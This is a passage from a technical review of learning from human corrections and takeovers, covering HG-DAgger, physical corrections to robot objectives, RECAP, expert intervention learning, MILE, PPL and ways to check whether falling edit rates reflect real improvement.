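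Kelly and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with DAgger and plain imitation on a two-lane road with stationary cars to steer around. All three methods started from the same policy, trained on 10,000 of the expert's actions, and added 2,000 more in each of five rounds, except that HG-DAgger added fewer in the last round because its policy rarely needed rescuing by then. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the policy was in control more of the time, and the researchers suspect that the apparent steering delay made the driver's labels worse.

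They also trained policies on a real car with simulated obstacles. In the tests, the imitation policy hit one obstacle and left the road six times, the DAgger policy hit one obstacle and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. Judging from the reported rates, the first two policies each drove only about a kilometre, and Kelly and colleagues warn against reading much into the difference.

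HG-DAgger depends on a person who can spot danger and react quickly. It also leaves out part of the correction. The training data include the driver's actions that got the car away from the edge, but not the policy's earlier actions that took it there, even as bad examples.

### A push as evidence about what the person wants

DAgger teaches a policy which action to take in a given situation. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) uses corrections to learn the person's objective instead. In the paper's main example, a robot carries a mug and someone pushes its arm closer to the table. The robot should conclude that the person wants the mug lower and keep it low for the rest of the task without being pushed again.

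A push is also easier for people to give than a full demonstration. Schmittle and colleagues cite a study in which people's skill at assembling something by hand hardly predicted how well they could guide a robot arm through the same job.

The robot gives each path $\xi$ a cost $\theta \cdot \Phi(\xi)$, where $\Phi$ lists the path's features and $\theta$ holds the robot's current estimate of how much the person dislikes each one. After a push, it works out the corrected path and compares it with the path it had planned:

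$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\,\big(\Phi(\xi_{\text{corrected}}) - \Phi(\xi_{\text{planned}})\big)$$

This is the preference perceptron's update with a step size $\alpha$, and with a minus sign because the weights measure cost instead of utility. It follows from a human response model in which people are more likely to make a push the more it lowers the cost. The robot looks for weights that explain the push without moving far from its current estimate, so it maximises

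$$-\theta \cdot \big(\Phi(\xi_{\text{corrected}}) - \Phi(\xi_{\text{planned}})\big) - \frac{1}{2\alpha}\,\|\theta - \theta_t\|^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\theta$ to zero gives the update.

Suppose the robot tracks the mug's height and its closeness to a laptop, both on a scale from 0 to 1. At first it cares only about the laptop. The person pushes the arm down, and the lower path happens to pass slightly closer to the laptop. With $\alpha = 1$, the weights change as follows:

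| Feature | Planned path | Corrected path | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Closeness to the laptop | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.9 |

Under the old weights, the planned path had a penalty of 0.2 and the corrected path 0.3, so the robot chose the planned path, which held the mug higher. Under the new weights, the penalties are 0.58 and 0.42, so the robot chooses the corrected path.

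But the robot now also gives slightly less weight to the laptop, which the person never intended. According to *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Bajcsy and colleagues showed in 2018 that updating only the feature that changed most reduces such unintended learning. In the example, the height weight would still rise to 0.5 and the laptop weight would stay at 1. However, the rule ignores the second change when a person means to make two, and its choice of feature depends on how the developer scales the features.

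Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) report in *Physical Interaction as Communication* that learning from pushes improved both task performance and people's satisfaction. But a correction can take more than one push. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) argues that successive pushes are connected and that learning from each separately loses information. For instance, someone might lift a robot's arm and then move it sideways to get it past a vase. A robot that learned from the lift alone would conclude that the person wants the arm high.

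### Pushes the robot can't explain

The update can only change the weights of features the robot already has. Suppose the robot tracks the mug's height but has no feature for laptops. Someone pushes the arm sideways, away from a laptop, and accidentally lowers the mug from 0.8 to 0.7. The update adds 0.1 to the weight on height. The robot will carry the next mug a little lower, and it may still pass over the laptop.

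In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) observe that such a push looks inefficient to the robot. A light push downwards would have been enough if the person had only wanted the mug lower, but this person pushed hard and sideways. The robot can therefore compare the actual push with the gentlest one that would have changed its known features by the same amount. The larger the gap, the less likely it is that those features explain the push, and the smaller the step the robot takes. If it scaled the step down to a tenth, the height weight would rise by 0.01 instead of 0.1.

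Bobu and colleagues tested this on recorded human corrections and then with people correcting a real robot arm, and found less unintended learning. In 2020 they extended the idea to demonstrations.

This keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but it still hasn't learned to avoid the laptop, so the person will have to push the arm away again next time. The robot also can't easily distinguish a push made for an unknown reason from a clumsy push made for a known one, so it may learn too slowly from people who aren't used to handling robots. Still, learning too little is usually safer than learning the wrong thing if the system will retain its errors.

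The next step is to teach the missing feature. In Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), which *Environment Edits* builds on, a person moves the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example by starting above the laptop and moving away from it. A neural network then learns a feature whose value falls along each path.

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

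Even when a person moves a robot's arm deliberately, the correction can have several explanations. Dragging the arm away from a laptop may also move it away from the table's edge, lengthen its path and change its posture. If a cup is beside the laptop, the robot can't tell from the movement which object the person wanted to avoid.

*Environment Edits* proposes keeping the robot's movement fixed and having the person change the scene. The system replays the movement while the person moves objects around, until the movement is acceptable. Because the robot's path, speed and posture stay the same, they can't explain the edit. People make these edits in extended reality, where a virtual robot can pass over a virtual laptop without risk. They can also change an object's properties, for example by swapping an empty cup for a full one.

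FERRET describes each object by its position relative to the robot's hand, its type, and properties such as "fragile" or "open". Moving the laptop 20 centimetres left changes its relative position in the same way as moving the arm 20 centimetres right, so one model can learn from both kinds of correction. The researchers compared this "relational" model with FERL and with two models that also represent how objects relate to each other.

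In the test with the cup beside the laptop, no model learned from movements of the arm to avoid only the laptop; they all marked the area around both objects as bad. When the traces moved the laptop instead, the relational model came close to the right answer. The two more flexible models learned to avoid too wide an area, and FERL couldn't connect the preference to the laptop.

The researchers also wanted the robot to avoid the laptop only when it was carrying an open cup. The flexible models did better in this test, with almost no error for the closed cup. But the test used arm movements, so it is evidence for describing objects in more detail, not for editing the scene.

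The researchers made all the traces themselves and plan a study with users, so they don't yet know whether people would choose to edit a scene or would do it consistently. An edit can also be ambiguous. Moving a laptop away from the robot's path may also move it away from the cup, and the person may have intended either change.

### RECAP

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, has combined takeovers with reinforcement learning on much harder tasks. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) call the method RECAP, for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". Their model, $\pi^*_{0.6}$, is a vision–language–action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In the experiments it controlled two arms with grippers.

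RECAP starts with a general model pre-trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations of many tasks on different robots. The researchers fine-tune this model on demonstrations of one task and let it practise. It does some practice runs alone, while in others an expert watches, takes over by remote control when something goes wrong and shows the robot how to recover. People mark each run as a success or a failure. The researchers then retrain the model on everything collected for that task, and can repeat the process. Each time they start again from the pre-trained model, which they found keeps the retrained model from drifting over several rounds.

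#### The value function

A run can fail because of a much earlier mistake. Physical Intelligence's 2025 post about the model gives the example of a robot that struggles to insert a portafilter, the part that holds the ground coffee, into an espresso machine because it picked the portafilter up at the wrong angle. An expert who takes over at that point corrects the insertion, but the robot also needs to learn that the grasp was wrong.

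A second model, the value function, deals with this. From the camera images and the instruction, it predicts how many steps remain until the task is done. A failed run counts as a very long one. The change in this prediction gives an action's advantage:

$$A = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Here $V(o_t)$, the value at time $t$, is the negative of the predicted number of steps remaining, and each step has a reward $r$ of −1. Suppose each step is one second and the value function predicts that a shirt will take another 60 seconds to fold. Ten seconds later, the robot has crumpled the shirt and the prediction is 70. The advantage is $-10 - 70 + 60 = -20$, because the robot is now 20 seconds behind the original prediction. If the prediction had fallen to 40, the advantage would have been +10.

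RECAP turns the advantage into a label by comparing it with a threshold for the task. The label is a short text in the model's input, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". The different kinds of data get their labels in different ways:

| Data | Label |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations in general pre-training | Positive or negative, according to the value function |
| Demonstrations in the first fine-tuning on a task | Always positive |
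| The robot's own actions | Positive or negative, according to the value function |
| The expert's actions during a takeover | Always positive |

RECAP trains the model to produce good actions after a positive label and bad actions after a negative one. During deployment, the input always contains the positive label, so the robot produces the kind of action that followed that label in training. Researchers can therefore train on failed runs without teaching the robot to repeat them. RECAP can also keep the actions that led to a takeover and label them as bad, whereas HG-DAgger leaves them out.

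The rule for takeovers assumes that the expert's corrections are good. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification in the 2026 Robotics: Science and Systems version of their paper. Experts don't always act optimally, and taking over in the middle of a movement is disruptive. A slow recovery gets the same positive label as a fast one, even though the aim is to make the robot faster. The researchers see corrections mainly as a way to fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it wouldn't find by itself, and they rely on practice to improve speed and fine detail.

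#### Results

The researchers measured success rates and throughput, the number of successful runs per hour. The table compares the final models with models that had only the general pre-training and the first fine-tuning on demonstrations.

| Task | Time limit | Change after RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | Throughput rose by 50% over two rounds. Success was already high. |
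| Folding varied laundry, measured on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | Throughput more than doubled and failures fell by about half. |
| Making a double espresso | 200 seconds | Throughput more than doubled and failures fell by about half. |
| Assembling, labelling and stacking a box | 600 seconds | Throughput dropped in the first round, then improved about twofold in the second. |

The final success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. The researchers also ran the espresso robot for 13 hours and had a robot fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

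These are large gains on difficult tasks, but the company measured them itself, and the researchers tested the robot on each task in the same setting where it had practised. The results therefore show how much a robot can improve at a particular job in a particular place, which is useful to a factory but doesn't establish how well the improvement carries over elsewhere.

How the system used the data mattered a great deal. Amin and colleagues trained models on the same T-shirt data with two established reinforcement-learning methods, and neither method improved much on the starting model.

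#### How much the corrections contributed

The gains in the table come from practice and corrections together, and the experiments show only roughly how much each contributed. Practice alone can clearly help a lot. The 50% improvement on T-shirts came from two rounds of 300 runs without any human corrections. In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting in a position from which it often failed. After two rounds of 600 runs, again without corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time.

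For box assembly, each round included 600 runs by the robot alone and 360 with takeovers. The researchers did not train a comparison model without the takeovers, so it's impossible to tell how much the takeovers contributed to the improvement.

The 2026 version adds the reverse test, with a model trained on demonstrations and corrections but not on the robot's own runs. This model was worse at folding T-shirts and shorts than the model trained on everything. That agrees with the researchers' view that corrections alone aren't enough, but the test is hard to interpret because the restricted model had less data overall and may have learned from few corrections or none. The paper describes the practice data for this task as free of corrections in one place, but includes corrections in the comparison in another.

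Amin and colleagues write that how much corrections help relative to practice depends on the task, and that using both generally works best. That is plausible, particularly for long tasks in which a robot alone might never reach the later stages. But RECAP's results are much better evidence for the whole combination than for takeovers in particular. A developer with a limited budget for experts would still have to compare corrections and practice on their own task.

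### Agents built on language models

Physical Intelligence argues that compounding mistakes are less of a problem for language models, because they produce a fixed output instead of continually interacting with an environment. That is true of an assistant that drafts an email, but a model that can search files, run programs and send messages does interact with an environment, so the argument for DAgger applies to it too.

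Suppose Tom asks his assistant to arrange the budget meeting. It searches his contacts for "Priya" and picks Priya Rao instead of Priya Raman. It then checks the wrong calendar, finds a time that suits the wrong person and starts to write the invitation. Each later step is reasonable given the one before it. Training only on examples in which the assistant picks the right contact wouldn't teach it to notice the problem at step three and go back.

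Tom can correct the assistant in two ways. He can take over and open the right contact himself, which adds to the log an action to imitate in a situation the assistant reached. Or he can redirect it by typing "Raman, not Rao", in which case the assistant still has to work out what to undo. His remark then becomes part of the input, and the training target is the sequence of steps that finally satisfies him. A developer who trained the assistant to imitate the whole log would also teach it to pick Rao first. To avoid this, they could follow HG-DAgger and imitate only the steps from the correction onwards, or follow RECAP and keep the earlier steps with a negative label. They could also make a preference pair from the wrong action and the corrected one, provided both start from the same situation.

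Developers can also get corrections from another model, much as a planner labelled every state the policy reached in the Mario experiment. A stronger model can label thousands of steps that Tom would never look at. Its corrections are useful when the task has a checkable answer, such as code that must pass a test. But they can't account for which Priya Tom meant, or that he never holds meetings before ten, unless that information is in the model's input. Training on these corrections therefore makes the agent behave more like the stronger model, which may or may not be what Tom wants.

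TellOnce, the study of corrections to coding agents described earlier, falls into this second group because a simulated user supplied the criticism. In DoubleAgents, the seminar organizer, real people edited an agent's steps as it worked, but the system stored their edits as written records and rules without retraining the model. So neither study measures how much a language-model agent improves when it trains on people's takeovers. The results from cars and robots are a reason to try this training, but they don't provide an estimate of the gain for language-model agents.

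Two conditions from the robot work may be harder to meet here. First, people have to notice a mistake in time. A driver sees the car approaching the edge, but Tom may not be watching when the assistant picks the wrong contact, and he might find out only when Priya Rao accepts the invitation. Second, recovery has to be possible. An agent can close the wrong calendar, but it can't unsend an email or restore a deleted file that has no backup. In DAgger's terms, $u$ is large for such actions, and learning to recover from them is of little use. A developer should have the agent ask before taking them, which also lets Tom correct them before they do damage.

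## What the moment of intervention adds

When Tom stops his assistant from inviting the wrong Priya, he shows it which contact he meant and how long he was willing to let it carry on. Anyone who watches a system and takes over gives it the same two signals, one through their action and the other through its timing. HG-DAgger trains only on the action, and RECAP judges the steps before a takeover by how runs turn out, not by when people step in.

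### One takeover, several constraints

Suppose a small robot car drives down a corridor and chooses a steering action at every step. It drives well for 45 steps, then drifts towards the wall for 15. The person watching takes over, steers it back to the middle in another 15 steps and lets go. A developer can turn this into four training constraints:

| Steps | What happens | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
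| 1–45 | The car drives and the person does nothing | These actions are good enough |
| 46–60 | The car drifts and the person still does nothing | These actions are bad |
| 61–75 | The person steers | In each position, the person's action is better than any other |
| 61–75, as the car had planned them | The person's path replaces the plan | The person's path is better than the planned one |

The person did nothing at either step 30 or step 50, but the table counts step 30 as approval and step 50 as a mistake. The log doesn't show when the trouble started, so the developer has to assume how long it lasted before the person reacted.

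### Good enough until someone takes over

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, use the first three rows. (They first presented the method in *Learning from Interventions* (2020).) Their learner estimates a cost $Q(s, a)$ for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and the car always picks the cheapest action. With $B$ as the highest acceptable cost, the three constraints are:

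- $Q(s, a) \le B$ for an action the person tolerated
- $Q(s, a) > B$ for an action shortly before a takeover
- $Q(s, a) < Q(s, a')$ for every other action $a'$, when the person chose $a$

Training penalizes each violation by its size. If $B$ is 0, a tolerated action with a cost of 0.3 adds 0.3 to the loss, while one with a cost of −0.5 adds nothing. The learner therefore doesn't have to work out which of two tolerated actions the person would have preferred, which saves a lot of feedback if the person only wants to be left in peace. (As published, the losses have no margin, so a model that gave every action a cost of exactly $B$ would incur no penalty. Anyone implementing them should require a small gap.)

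Training on the third constraint alone would give HG-DAgger. Spencer and colleagues show that a learner trained this way can copy the person's recoveries perfectly and still keep needing them, because its training gives it no incentive to avoid situations that need a recovery. The first two constraints provide that incentive. In theory they are enough on their own, so a car could learn to avoid interventions from a log that recorded only when someone pressed an emergency stop. The proof assumes that people step in as soon as the car leaves the acceptable region.

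Spencer and colleagues tested expert intervention learning on a one-tenth-scale car that chose among 64 short manoeuvres. They marked the last 15 steps before each takeover, about three metres of driving, as bad. On a sharp right turn with a human supervisor, HG-DAgger stopped colliding sooner, after 560 steps, 223 of them driven by the person. Expert intervention learning needed 1,120 steps, 311 of them driven by the person. But HG-DAgger's car weaved, and its steering ended up about 60% jerkier. The researchers attribute this to HG-DAgger having trained largely on abrupt recoveries, while their own learner also trained on the smooth driving that nobody had interrupted.

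In simulations of a corridor and a turn, expert intervention learning needed the least data of the methods tested. But the simulated supervisor took over exactly when a cost crossed a threshold, which is what the method assumes people do.

*Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) interprets the timing differently. People who supervise a robot arm tend to take over when it has trouble entering a bottleneck, such as a narrow opening, and to return control once it is through. The takeovers mark where the task is hard. The paper's method gives these moments more weight in imitation but does not treat the earlier steps as bad.

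### What the person expects the robot to do

A supervisor usually can't see a robot's next action before the robot takes it, so the decision to step in depends on a guess. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, build this guess into a human response model. The probability that the person intervenes in situation $s$ is

$$P(\text{intervene} \mid s) = \sum_{a} \pi_h(a \mid s)\; \Phi\Big(Q(s, a) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \hat\pi(\cdot \mid s)}\big[Q(s, a')\big] - c\Big)$$

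The terms are:

- $\pi_h(a \mid s)$ is the person's own policy, the probability that they would choose action $a$ if they were in control. It grows exponentially with the action's value, as in the choice model of Jeon and colleagues.
- $Q(s, a)$ is the value of that action. Here higher is better, whereas Spencer and colleagues use $Q$ for a cost.
- $\hat\pi$ is the person's mental model of the robot, the probabilities they assign to its possible next actions. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the average value of what they think it will do.
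- $c$ is the effort of intervening. The higher it is, the larger the expected improvement has to be.
- $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. When the expected improvement exactly equals $c$, it gives 0.5.

The sum averages over the actions the person might take. The robot has no access to $Q$, but $\pi_h$ grows exponentially with value, so the difference in value between two actions equals the difference between their log-probabilities under $\pi_h$. Korkmaz and Bıyık can therefore replace every $Q$ with $\ln \pi_h$ and train only two neural networks, one for the person's policy and one for the person's mental model.

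Suppose a robot is carrying a glass towards the edge of a counter. In the robot's place, the person would slow down with probability 0.9 and keep going with probability 0.1, so the log-probabilities are −0.11 and −2.30. The person expects the robot to slow down with probability only 0.2, so the expected value of the robot's action is $0.2 \times (-0.11) + 0.8 \times (-2.30) = -1.86$. Slowing down is better by 1.76. If $c$ is 1, subtracting it leaves 0.76, and $\Phi(0.76)$ is 0.78. The same calculation for keeping going gives 0.07. Weighting these by the person's own probabilities gives an intervention probability of $0.9 \times 0.78 + 0.1 \times 0.07$, or 0.71.

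The next table changes the person's expectation and the effort, one at a time:

| Expected chance that the robot slows down | Effort $c$ | Probability of intervening |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.36 |

The person wants the same thing in all three rows, and the glass is equally close to the edge.

Training uses two equally weighted losses. The first applies at every step and compares the predicted probability of an intervention with whether the person intervened. The second applies only when the person took over and raises the probability of the person's action. Steps without an intervention also change the policy, because the policy has to make the person's inaction likely. After training, the robot uses only the policy.

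Korkmaz and Bıyık tested their method, MILE, on a robot arm that had to put an octagonal block through a matching hole. The arm started with a policy that couldn't complete the task. After four rounds of three supervised attempts each, it succeeded 80% of the time with MILE, while HG-DAgger and two other imitation methods barely improved. MILE also did best, or tied for best, on four simulated tasks, but those results are weaker evidence because the simulated supervisor used MILE's own formula to decide when to step in.

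In a separate study with ten people, the model predicted interventions better than an ordinary neural network and better than always guessing that nobody would intervene. That guess would be right about two thirds of the time, because the participants were in control roughly 30% to 40% of the time. Most participants rated the method's effectiveness as adequate.

The researchers set the effort term $c$ by hand for each task, to values from 3 to 150, and adjusted the spread of the normal distribution along with it. This makes $c$ a tuning constant rather than a measure of effort. MILE uses only the current situation, although a supervisor may wait a few seconds to see whether the robot recovers. It also assumes that the supervisor's mental model of the robot is accurate.

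### Copying a correction into the next second

Expert intervention learning uses the steps that led to a takeover, while *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) considers the steps that the takeover prevented. If a driver steers left to avoid a parked car, the robot's own steering would also have been wrong a moment later, a little closer to the car. The log contains no correction for those later positions because the driver's intervention kept the robot from reaching them.

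The method, PPL, fills them in:

1. The robot proposes an action. A simulator predicts where the robot would be over the next ten steps, about one second, if it kept repeating that action.
2. The person sees this path on a screen and takes over if it leads to trouble.
3. PPL copies the correction to the first $L$ predicted positions. In each of them, it records that the person's action is better than the robot's.
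4. Training combines a preference loss on these pairs, similar to DPO but without a reference model, with ordinary imitation of what the person actually did.

The copied labels are guesses, since nobody saw the person act in those positions. A gentle turn that clears the parked car from 20 metres away may not clear it from five. Cai and colleagues bound the resulting loss, with $J$ as the total reward:

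$$J(\pi_h) - J(\pi_n) = O\big(\sqrt{\epsilon + \delta_{\text{pref}}} + \delta_{\text{dist}}\big)$$

The left side is how far the robot's policy $\pi_n$ falls short of the person's. On the right, $\epsilon$ is the error left after training. The term $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ measures how much the copied labels differ from what the person would really do, and $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ measures how much the positions in the data differ from those the robot visits. Copying further ahead lowers $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ but raises $\delta_{\text{pref}}$. The theorem doesn't determine how far ahead is best. In the driving tests, four steps, or 0.4 seconds, worked best.

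After 10,000 steps of simulated driving with human supervisors, about 2,900 of them driven by people, PPL's policy reached its destination in 76% of test drives. The next best method reached 46%, with people driving 4,900 steps. Expert intervention learning reached 1%, possibly because the task was harder than the one Spencer and colleagues used. Their car chose from ready-made manoeuvres and scored them on a few features, while the car in this test had to set its steering and acceleration from 259 sensor values. Even so, the 1% result suggests that their earlier finding may not carry over to harder control problems.

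The researchers also tested PPL with parts removed, using a trained policy in place of the person. The full method succeeded in 81% of drives. Imitating only the real corrections gave 42%, and imitating the corrective action in the predicted positions gave 36%. So the corrective action was a poor one to copy in those positions, but the comparison was still useful, because steering left half a second later may not be the best action but is better than driving on.

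All the experiments were in simulation. PPL also needs a prediction of the robot's path. For the car, a simple physics model that treated all other traffic as stationary reached 78%, nearly as good as the full simulator. An office assistant has no such model for predicting what Tom's colleagues will do next.

### Inferring the goal from the timing

MILE and PPL use interventions to train a policy. Two studies from 2026 examine what the timing of an intervention reveals about the person's goal. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang and colleagues analysed 3,585 corrections from 120 people. Each person watched a robot arm put shapes into holes of matching colours and could grab the arm at any time. The researchers had planned the arm's movements in advance and aimed some slightly off target or at the wrong hole.

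They first trained a model to predict when a person would step in, given the movement and the correct hole. Bayes' rule then turns this around. If all goals $g$ are equally likely at the start, then after a person interrupts the movement $\xi$ at time $t_c$,

$$P(g \mid t_c, \xi) \propto P(t_c \mid g, \xi)$$

Suppose the arm is moving towards the red hole and someone grabs it halfway. The model gives an intervention at this moment a probability of 0.02 if red is correct and 0.10 if blue is correct. If red and blue are the only candidates and were equally likely beforehand, the probability of blue is 0.83 before the person has moved the arm.

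In this early phase, for interventions in the first 90% of a movement, combining the timing with where the person grabbed the arm and the direction of their first push located the goal better than the timing alone or the position and direction alone. When later interventions were included, adding the timing made the estimate worse than position and direction alone. Once the person had let go, the timing added nothing, because most people released the gripper very close to the hole. A robot can therefore use the timing to react sooner, but in a task this simple it learns the goal a few seconds later anyway.

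In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) turned the same recordings into preference pairs. They kept the 876 corrections that came in the first 90% of each movement and trained neural networks to give better situations a higher value. They built the pairs using four methods. Two methods compare the person's path with the one it replaced, either as a whole or at 30 matching points. The other two use only the movement before the intervention. One assumes that the movement's value falls at every step until the person steps in, and the other assumes that it rises to a peak before falling.

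The researchers tested the learned values on two tasks, finding the goal and predicting how long it will be until the person intervenes. The error on the first task is a KL divergence from a distribution centred on the correct position, and the error on the second is the average mistake in the predicted time.

| Pairs | Error in finding the goal | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected and planned path, as wholes | 0.703 | 1.12 s |
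| Corrected and planned path, step by step | 0.073 | 1.18 s |
| Value falls until the intervention | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
| Value rises, then falls | 0.239 | 1.11 s |

Comparing whole paths gives only one pair per correction and hides where the paths differ, which probably explains much of the gap between the first two rows. The whole-path result also varied a lot between runs, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.35. The falling-value pairs gave the best forecasts, even though the assumption behind them is crude, because a movement that starts well and gets closer to the right hole should gain value for a while.

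A model that kept both kinds of value, step-by-step and falling, did about as well on each task as the better of the two, but not significantly better than the best single model on either. Its results, like those of most of the other models, held up on people whose corrections were not in its training data. The exceptions were the step-by-step model, which got worse at forecasting, and a version of MILE that the researchers had adapted to learn values, which got worse at finding the goal.

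Wang and Fitzgerald tested whether the forecasts depended on how values changed over time by shuffling their order. The forecast errors rose for five of the six models, which is reasonable evidence that trouble builds up before people step in.

But the figures come from an easier problem than a working robot would face. Training used the correct goals as well as the preference pairs, and the forecasts also relied on the correct goal. The forecasts covered only movements that someone interrupted, so the models never had to predict whether an intervention would happen. Most importantly, the researchers did not use the learned values to control a robot, so they did not test whether a robot that followed these values would need fewer corrections.

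### When silence is not approval

All of these methods depend on the person reacting when something goes wrong. Suppose one in five stretches of a robot's work is bad, and the supervisor never interrupts a good one. If they interrupt 71% of the bad ones, as in the first row of the MILE example, a stretch they leave alone has only a 7% chance of being bad. If they trust the robot and interrupt 20% of the bad ones, as in the second row, the chance is 17%, only slightly below the 20% chance without a supervisor.

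Slow reactions are the easiest problem to correct, because the error has a known direction. If a supervisor takes a second to react and the robot acts ten times a second, at least the last ten steps before a takeover should be labeled bad. Spencer and colleagues chose their 15 steps to match how far ahead the car planned, which they considered much longer than the reaction time. Reaction time might matter more on another robot. A developer can measure it by having the robot make obvious but harmless mistakes and timing the response, much as MIND MELD uses calibration drives.

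This won't help with people who wait on purpose. Of the 3,585 corrections in the robot arm study, only 876 came early enough for Wang and Fitzgerald to use, so about three quarters started in the last tenth of the movement. Some participants may not have been able to tell earlier that the arm would miss. Others may have found it easier to nudge the gripper at the end than to guide it most of the way. A learner that marked the first 80% of those movements as good enough would approve many that were heading for the wrong place.

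Inattention doesn't delay a correction by any typical amount. If someone looks at their phone for two minutes, those two minutes look like approval, and neither expert intervention learning nor MILE has a variable for whether the person was watching. Spencer and colleagues tested something close to this by making their simulated supervisor more and more tolerant. When it hardly ever stepped in, the car failed to learn. In another test, the supervisor scored similar situations sometimes as good and sometimes as bad, and performance stopped improving even with more data.

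MILE handles trust better than the other factors, at least in theory, since a person who expects the robot to do well has less reason to step in. But Wang and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that people intervened sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seemed more competent. Perhaps people hold a competent robot to a higher standard. If so, trust can change what people will accept from the robot as well as what they expect, and a developer can't assume that trust always delays interventions.

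In MILE, fatigue would raise $c$, the effort of intervening. In the example, raising $c$ from 1 to 2 halved the probability of an intervention. But MILE keeps $c$ fixed, so if a supervisor tires over an hour and intervenes less, the drop has to be attributed to something else, most simply an improvement in the robot. Comparing how often the same person interrupts the same planted mistake at the beginning and end of a session would distinguish fatigue from improvement.

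A sensible precaution is to give takeovers more weight than silence, and to count silence only where there is some sign that the person was watching. That sign might be a hand on a robot's controller or, for Tom's assistant, an open window scrolled to the step. The remaining steps are better left unlabelled, like unedited sentences in a text log. A developer can also train one model with the silent steps and one without, as in the comparison with HG-DAgger, to find out whether they help.

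## Checking the result and finding what went wrong

Suppose people edited 40% of the email assistant's drafts in March and, after two rounds of training on their edits, only 20% in June. Better drafts, a change in the people editing them, or both could explain the drop.

### Why people might correct less

Sporring puts the difficulty into one equation. If people only ever correct real errors, then

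$$P(\text{corrected}) = P(\text{error}) \times P(\text{corrected} \mid \text{error})$$

The log records only the share of drafts that people corrected, not how many drafts had an error. In March, perhaps half of all drafts had an error and people corrected 80% of those, which gives 40%. The 20% in June could mean that only a quarter of drafts now have an error and people still correct 80% of those, or that half still have an error and people now correct only 40% of those. A longer log would measure the 20% more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

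People can correct less for at least four reasons other than better drafts:

| What happened | What the log may show | Check |
|---|---|---|
| People gave up on the assistant | More abandoned drafts, more emails written from scratch, fewer requests | Time from request to sent email, with abandoned drafts included |
| People trust it too much | They send drafts sooner after opening them and correct fewer wrong facts | Planted errors |
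| People adapted to it | Longer instructions, easier requests | A trial with people who have never used it |
| People can't see the error | Nothing at first, then apologies and repeated work | Blind review of unedited drafts, and a count of later reversals |

The log alone can't confirm any of these. People also send drafts sooner when the drafts are good.

Developers can estimate the share of errors people catch by planting some. Suppose people corrected 60 factual errors per 1,000 drafts in March and 30 in June. Each month, the developer also put 50 false dates and names into other drafts, and people fixed 30 of them in March but only 15 in June. If people catch the assistant's own errors at the same rate, there were about 100 errors per 1,000 drafts in both months, and the assistant hasn't improved. But 50 planted errors is a small sample, so the true June figure could be anywhere from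 about 70 to 160. The software must also correct any planted errors that people miss before an email goes out, so this check is easier to run with paid reviewers than with Tom.

Blind review checks the drafts people left unedited. A reviewer reads a random sample without knowing which model wrote each draft or whether anyone edited it. Suppose the reviewer finds faults in 10% of the unedited drafts from March and 15% of those from June. In March, 60% of drafts went out unedited, so 6% of all drafts went out with a fault. In June, 80% went out unedited, so the figure was 12%. If every edit fixed a real fault, the share of drafts the assistant wrote with a fault fell from 46% to 32%. The assistant therefore improved, even though the share of emails that reached recipients with a fault doubled.

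The developer can separate changes in the model from changes in its users by using the March model for a random tenth of June's requests. If people now edit only 22% of its drafts, most of the fall in the edit rate comes from the users. Comparing new users with long-standing ones provides a similar check, although long-standing users may also edit less because those who disliked the assistant have left.

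Time to completion matters because checking takes time even when nobody changes anything. In a study by Benenson and colleagues that Sporring reviews, annotators needed about four seconds to decide that an image outline needed no clicks. Later rounds of correction also took longer, probably because the remaining errors were smaller and harder to find. An assistant can therefore halve the number of edits but save much less than half the time.

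Later reversals, such as Tom's follow-up "Sorry, I meant Friday", reveal some errors that everybody missed at first. They take time to appear, so the developer should count them over the same period after each email, say 14 days. Otherwise the newest model will look best because its errors have had the least time to surface.

### Was it informative, did the model learn, and was it worth it?

Sporring separates three claims that reports of success tend to conflate: that a correction was informative, that the model learned from it, and that what it learned was worth the human effort.

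Whether a correction is informative depends on why people make it. A developer can test a theory about people's reasons by using it to predict the next corrections in a log before seeing them. Accurate predictions don't establish that the parts people left alone are right, so Sporring suggests auditing a random sample of places that people saw and didn't correct. The developer can then compare three ways of training on those places: ignoring them, treating them as approved, or giving them a probability of being right based on the audit.

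A model may fail to learn from an informative correction, for example because it has no way to represent the reason for it. To test for learning, the developer compares the model before and after training on independently labelled cases. If the old model gives the right answer in case $j$ a probability of $p_j$ and the new model gives it $p'_j$, the estimated improvement over $m$ cases is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \big(\log_2 p'_j - \log_2 p_j\big)$$

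A case where the probability of the right answer rises from 0.4 to 0.8 adds one bit before averaging, and a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 subtracts one. Ambiguity in some cases affects both models equally, so it cancels out. The cases have to represent those the model will handle in use, and the developer must not have used them to train the model or choose between versions.

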